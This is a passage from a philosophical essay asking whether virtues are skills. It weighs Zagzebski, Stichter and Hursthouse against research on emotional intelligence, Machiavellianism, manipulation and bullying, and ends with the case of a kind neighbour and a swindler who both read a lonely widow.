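Zagzebski thinks that motivation does more than effectiveness to define a virtue, so she concludes that virtues are psychologically prior to skills. Stichter, in *Virtues as Skills in Virtue Epistemology*, replies that motivation comes first in learning ordinary skills too. He also thinks that Zagzebski's account counts against her position, because if skills provide the reliable success that virtue requires, then virtues are very much like skills.

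Stichter is right about the order in which people acquire motives and skills, but Zagzebski's claim is also about what makes something a virtue. Someone who longs to comfort people but does it clumsily already has part of what compassion requires, while longing to play the piano does not by itself make anyone a pianist to any degree. Agassi could be an expert at a sport he hated, but no one can be compassionate without caring about other people.

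Zagzebski and Stichter also disagree about why virtue is difficult. Like Wallace, Zagzebski attributes this to contrary inclinations, such as laziness, rather than to technical difficulties. Stichter answers that laziness also gets in the way of learning skills, and that it can be hard to know what honesty requires even when we have no wish to deceive anyone. For example, people disagree about whether it is acceptable to mislead the other side in a business negotiation.

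Moral skills help a negotiator with some difficulties, such as finding words that the other side won't misunderstand. But deciding whether it is acceptable to mislead them is not a technical problem, because she could be equally good at misleading people and at informing them and still not know which she ought to do.

Zagzebski's definition does not by itself rule out the misuse of a whole virtue, since on one reading the sergeant on the bridge counts as courageous. So the middle position also depends on the claim that a virtue's motive excludes bad ends, which is more plausible for justice than for courage.

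### What the wise and the wicked both notice

Rosalind Hursthouse finds similar abilities within practical wisdom. As Stichter describes her view, wise people have learned from experience to read a situation correctly, which includes noticing what others think and feel. They can tell, for example, when someone is only putting on a brave face.

Hursthouse also imagines a child being swept down a fast river. A well-meaning but inexperienced person jumps in at once and can't catch up with the child. A wise person runs along the bank until well ahead of the child, then jumps in. Both want to save the child and are willing to take the risk, but only the wise person knows how. A man trying to catch and drown a witness swimming away could use the same knowledge of the current.

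Hursthouse accepts that wise people and some wicked people may both be able to tell what others feel. Stichter gives the example of psychopaths who are as good as generous people at anticipating what others need, but use this ability to exploit people. He says that the ability has no moral value by itself, and that having it does not make a psychopath partly virtuous.

Hursthouse thinks that practical wisdom also includes judgements about what is worth pursuing, which psychopaths need not share. The part they may share is closer to cleverness, so their misuse of it need not contradict Aristotle's claim that no one can misuse practical wisdom.

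Generosity, similarly, takes more than goodwill. Stichter points out that people can fail to be generous because they concentrate on unimportant needs or misjudge what it would take to meet them. Giving psychopaths weapons also wouldn't be generous, even if that was what they wanted most. So a generous person has to know what people want and when giving it to them would be a bad idea.

### Emotional skill and cruelty at work

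Psychologists have studied whether people use such abilities for harm as well as for good. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* describes two studies of emotion regulation that Stéphane Côté and colleagues published in 2011. Emotion regulation here means knowing how best to change one's own emotions so that a situation turns out well.

In one study, participants completed a survey of moral identity, meaning how central kindness and compassion were to their sense of self. They then played a game in which each person decided how many points to take from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a player's chance of winning a lottery, but there would be no lottery if everyone took the maximum. People with a stronger moral identity took fewer points, especially if they were good at emotion regulation.

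The other study measured how Machiavellian people were, for example by asking whether they agreed that anyone who completely trusts others is asking for trouble. Participants also reported how they behaved at work, including whether they had publicly embarrassed someone. Machiavellian people were more likely to have treated colleagues badly, particularly if they were good at regulating emotions. Côté concluded that "emotional intelligence is not character" and compared it to verbal and mathematical skills, which people can use for moral or selfish goals.

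*Does Emotional Intelligence have a "Dark" Side?* (Davis and Nichols, 2016) reports that the workplace study had 252 participants, 73% of them women, with an average age of 39. The researchers tested participants' emotional ability, which is better evidence of skill than participants' ratings of themselves. But they relied on participants to report their own bad behaviour, and Machiavellian people may be more or less willing than others to admit to it.

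A stronger link between Machiavellianism and bad behaviour among emotionally skilled people can also mean either that skilled Machiavellians behave worse than unskilled ones or that skill goes with better behaviour among people who trust others. Suppose that, among people with little emotional skill, those who trust others commit 10 unkind acts a year and Machiavellians commit 20. If the figures for skilled people are 5 and 25, skilled Machiavellians are crueller than unskilled ones. If the figures are 2 and 20, they are no crueller, but the gap between the two groups still grows from 10 to 18 because skilled people who trust others are kinder. According to Davis and Nichols, the more skilled Machiavellians in the study behaved worse.

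They are inconsistent about how skill was related to bad behaviour overall. They say in one place that the relation was negative and in another that there was no direct link. Either way, more skilled people did not generally behave worse.

*Putting 'Emotional Intelligences' in Their Place*, a later discussion of the research, interprets both studies as showing that people with more emotional ability perform better, but that their personality explains whether they help or harm. On this reading, emotional ability is a two-way power, like medicine.

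This is good evidence that people can misuse moral skills, but it doesn't show that anyone misused a virtue. The researchers measured emotional skill separately from what people cared about, so the skill scores didn't measure kindness. The survey of moral identity didn't either, since people can wrongly think of themselves as compassionate.

Suppose researchers tried to measure kindness as a whole by combining a test of skill with years of observing what people do for others when they have nothing to gain. If someone with an excellent score then humiliated a colleague for fun, we could say that he had misused his kindness, or that he was less kind than his score suggested. We might learn from more observations how often he did such things, but to choose between these descriptions we would still need an account of what kindness is.

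### How common is the skilled manipulator?

Davis and Nichols reviewed 34 studies that linked emotional intelligence to bad outcomes, either for the people who had it or for others. They included only studies with statistically significant results, and excluded 14 that discussed harmful effects but found no significant ones. Their review therefore can't be used to estimate how often emotional skill goes with harm. They found that the bad effects were often indirect and depended on other qualities of the person.

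Grieve and Mahar found one of the clearer direct links, a correlation of 0.29 between emotional intelligence and emotional manipulation. Differences in one therefore account statistically for about 8% of the differences in the other. Among women the correlation was only 0.07, which accounts for about half of 1%. Participants rated their own emotional abilities, so the result may partly reflect confidence in handling other people.

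Other studies in the review suggest that emotional intelligence helps more with some kinds of deceit than with others, so someone who is good at faking emotions may still be easy to deceive. Porter and colleagues tested 100 people and found that those who rated themselves higher on perceiving and expressing emotion could fake emotions more convincingly and for longer, but were no better at hiding their real feelings. Baker and colleagues found that people with high emotional intelligence were overconfident about detecting lies and were more easily deceived.

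It is also easy to overstate how often people misuse these abilities. Davis and Nichols say in their discussion that disagreeable people with high emotional intelligence were prone to making others feel worse. But *Associations of the managing the emotions of others MEOS scale with personality* (Austin, Saklofske and colleagues, 2014) found that people with higher emotional intelligence were generally less inclined to do this. There was some evidence that the link was weaker among disagreeable people, but that does not show that emotional intelligence made them crueller.

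Many manipulative people may not be especially good at reading others. *The Dark Side of Emotion Recognition* reports that a substantial number of studies found worse emotion recognition in people who scored higher for narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. A single skilled swindler is still enough to show that moral skills can serve bad ends, but these findings suggest that the skills and motives of virtue often go together. Perhaps people who care about others learn more about them, as Zagzebski's account would lead us to expect, or understanding others makes people care more.

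Research on bullying has produced similarly mixed results. In *Social cognition and bullying*, Sutton, Smith and Swettenham (1999) suggested that a bully may be a cold, manipulative expert who organises gangs and uses subtle, indirect methods, rather than the stereotypical oaf who doesn't understand other people. They used stories to test children's *theory of mind*, their understanding of what other people think, want and feel. Monks (2000) reports that researchers had found superior theory of mind in older bullies but not in younger ones.

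Other researchers think bullies have poor social skills. *Mentalizing Emotions and Social Cognition in Bullies and Victims* describes an account in which bullies pick up only certain social cues, interpret them in a biased way and have fewer ways of responding to conflict. Belacchi and Benelli (2020), in *Meta-Representational Skills in Bullying Roles*, studied 117 primary school children aged eight to ten. Children who took hostile roles in bullying tended to be worse at defining words and less empathetic. Skill at defining words accounted for about 16% of the variation in the tendency to take aggressive roles, and empathy for a further 6%.

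*School Climate, Moral Disengagement and, Empathy as Predictors of Bullying in Adolescents* summarises a meta-analysis by Zych and colleagues, which found that understanding other people's emotions and sharing them were each associated with less bullying. If understanding were a neutral tool that bullies and kind children had equally, we would expect only sharing to be associated with less bullying.

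However, averages can hide the kind of bully Sutton and colleagues had in mind. Suppose a girl who reads people very well leads three followers who read them badly. The four bullies' average score may be below that of the rest of the class, even though the ringleader knows exactly which rumour will hurt most. The averages are more useful to a school deciding whether to teach children to understand each other's feelings, and they give little reason to fear that such lessons would generally produce more effective bullies.

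### Does the manipulator see what the kind person sees?

The middle position assumes we can separate the kind person's understanding from her concern for others. One could object that her concern affects everything she notices, so she and the manipulator don't share an ability.

Suppose a widow lives between a kind neighbour and a swindler. Both can tell that she is lonely. The neighbour also notices that she has stopped cooking, while the swindler notices that she leaves her bank statements on the kitchen table. This fits Zagzebski's view that a virtuous motive leads people to look for the facts they need to act on it.

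But, as with the honest father and his dishonest son, noticing different things does not show that two people have different abilities. The swindler could also notice the widow's cooking if it mattered to his plan.

A stronger version of the objection holds that the neighbour and the swindler share no neutral observation that the widow is lonely. The neighbour sees the widow's empty Sunday as a reason to help, while the swindler sees it as an opportunity. The neighbour doesn't first observe the loneliness and then consult her own wish to help.

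The neighbour may not be aware of two separate steps, but understanding can outlast concern, even when someone acquired it only because she cared. Suppose the neighbour learns that the widow once gave false evidence that sent the neighbour's brother to prison, and she stops caring about the widow. She still knows that Sundays are the widow's worst days and that the widow can't bear to hear her husband's name. She can now use what she learned through kindness to hurt the widow more precisely than a stranger could, as divorcing couples sometimes do to each other.

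Without that concern, the neighbour may gradually stop noticing new things about the widow, and in a few years what she knows will be out of date. This suggests that the ability needs a motive to sustain it, but the motive doesn't have to be good. If the neighbour hates the widow enough, she may watch her more closely than before.

A kind neighbour and the swindler most plausibly differ in their understanding of what is good for the widow, rather than of what she feels. She might welcome the swindler's company every evening, although it is slowly cutting her off from her old friends. The neighbour needs to see that this is bad for her, while the swindler needs to know only that she wants him there and that fewer people will ask questions.

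Even so, he could understand what the widow's friends mean to her, and separate her from them for that very reason. If he does, he knows everything the neighbour knows about her loss. Unlike the neighbour, he doesn't treat that loss as a reason to leave the widow alone, and getting better at reading people would not give him that reason.
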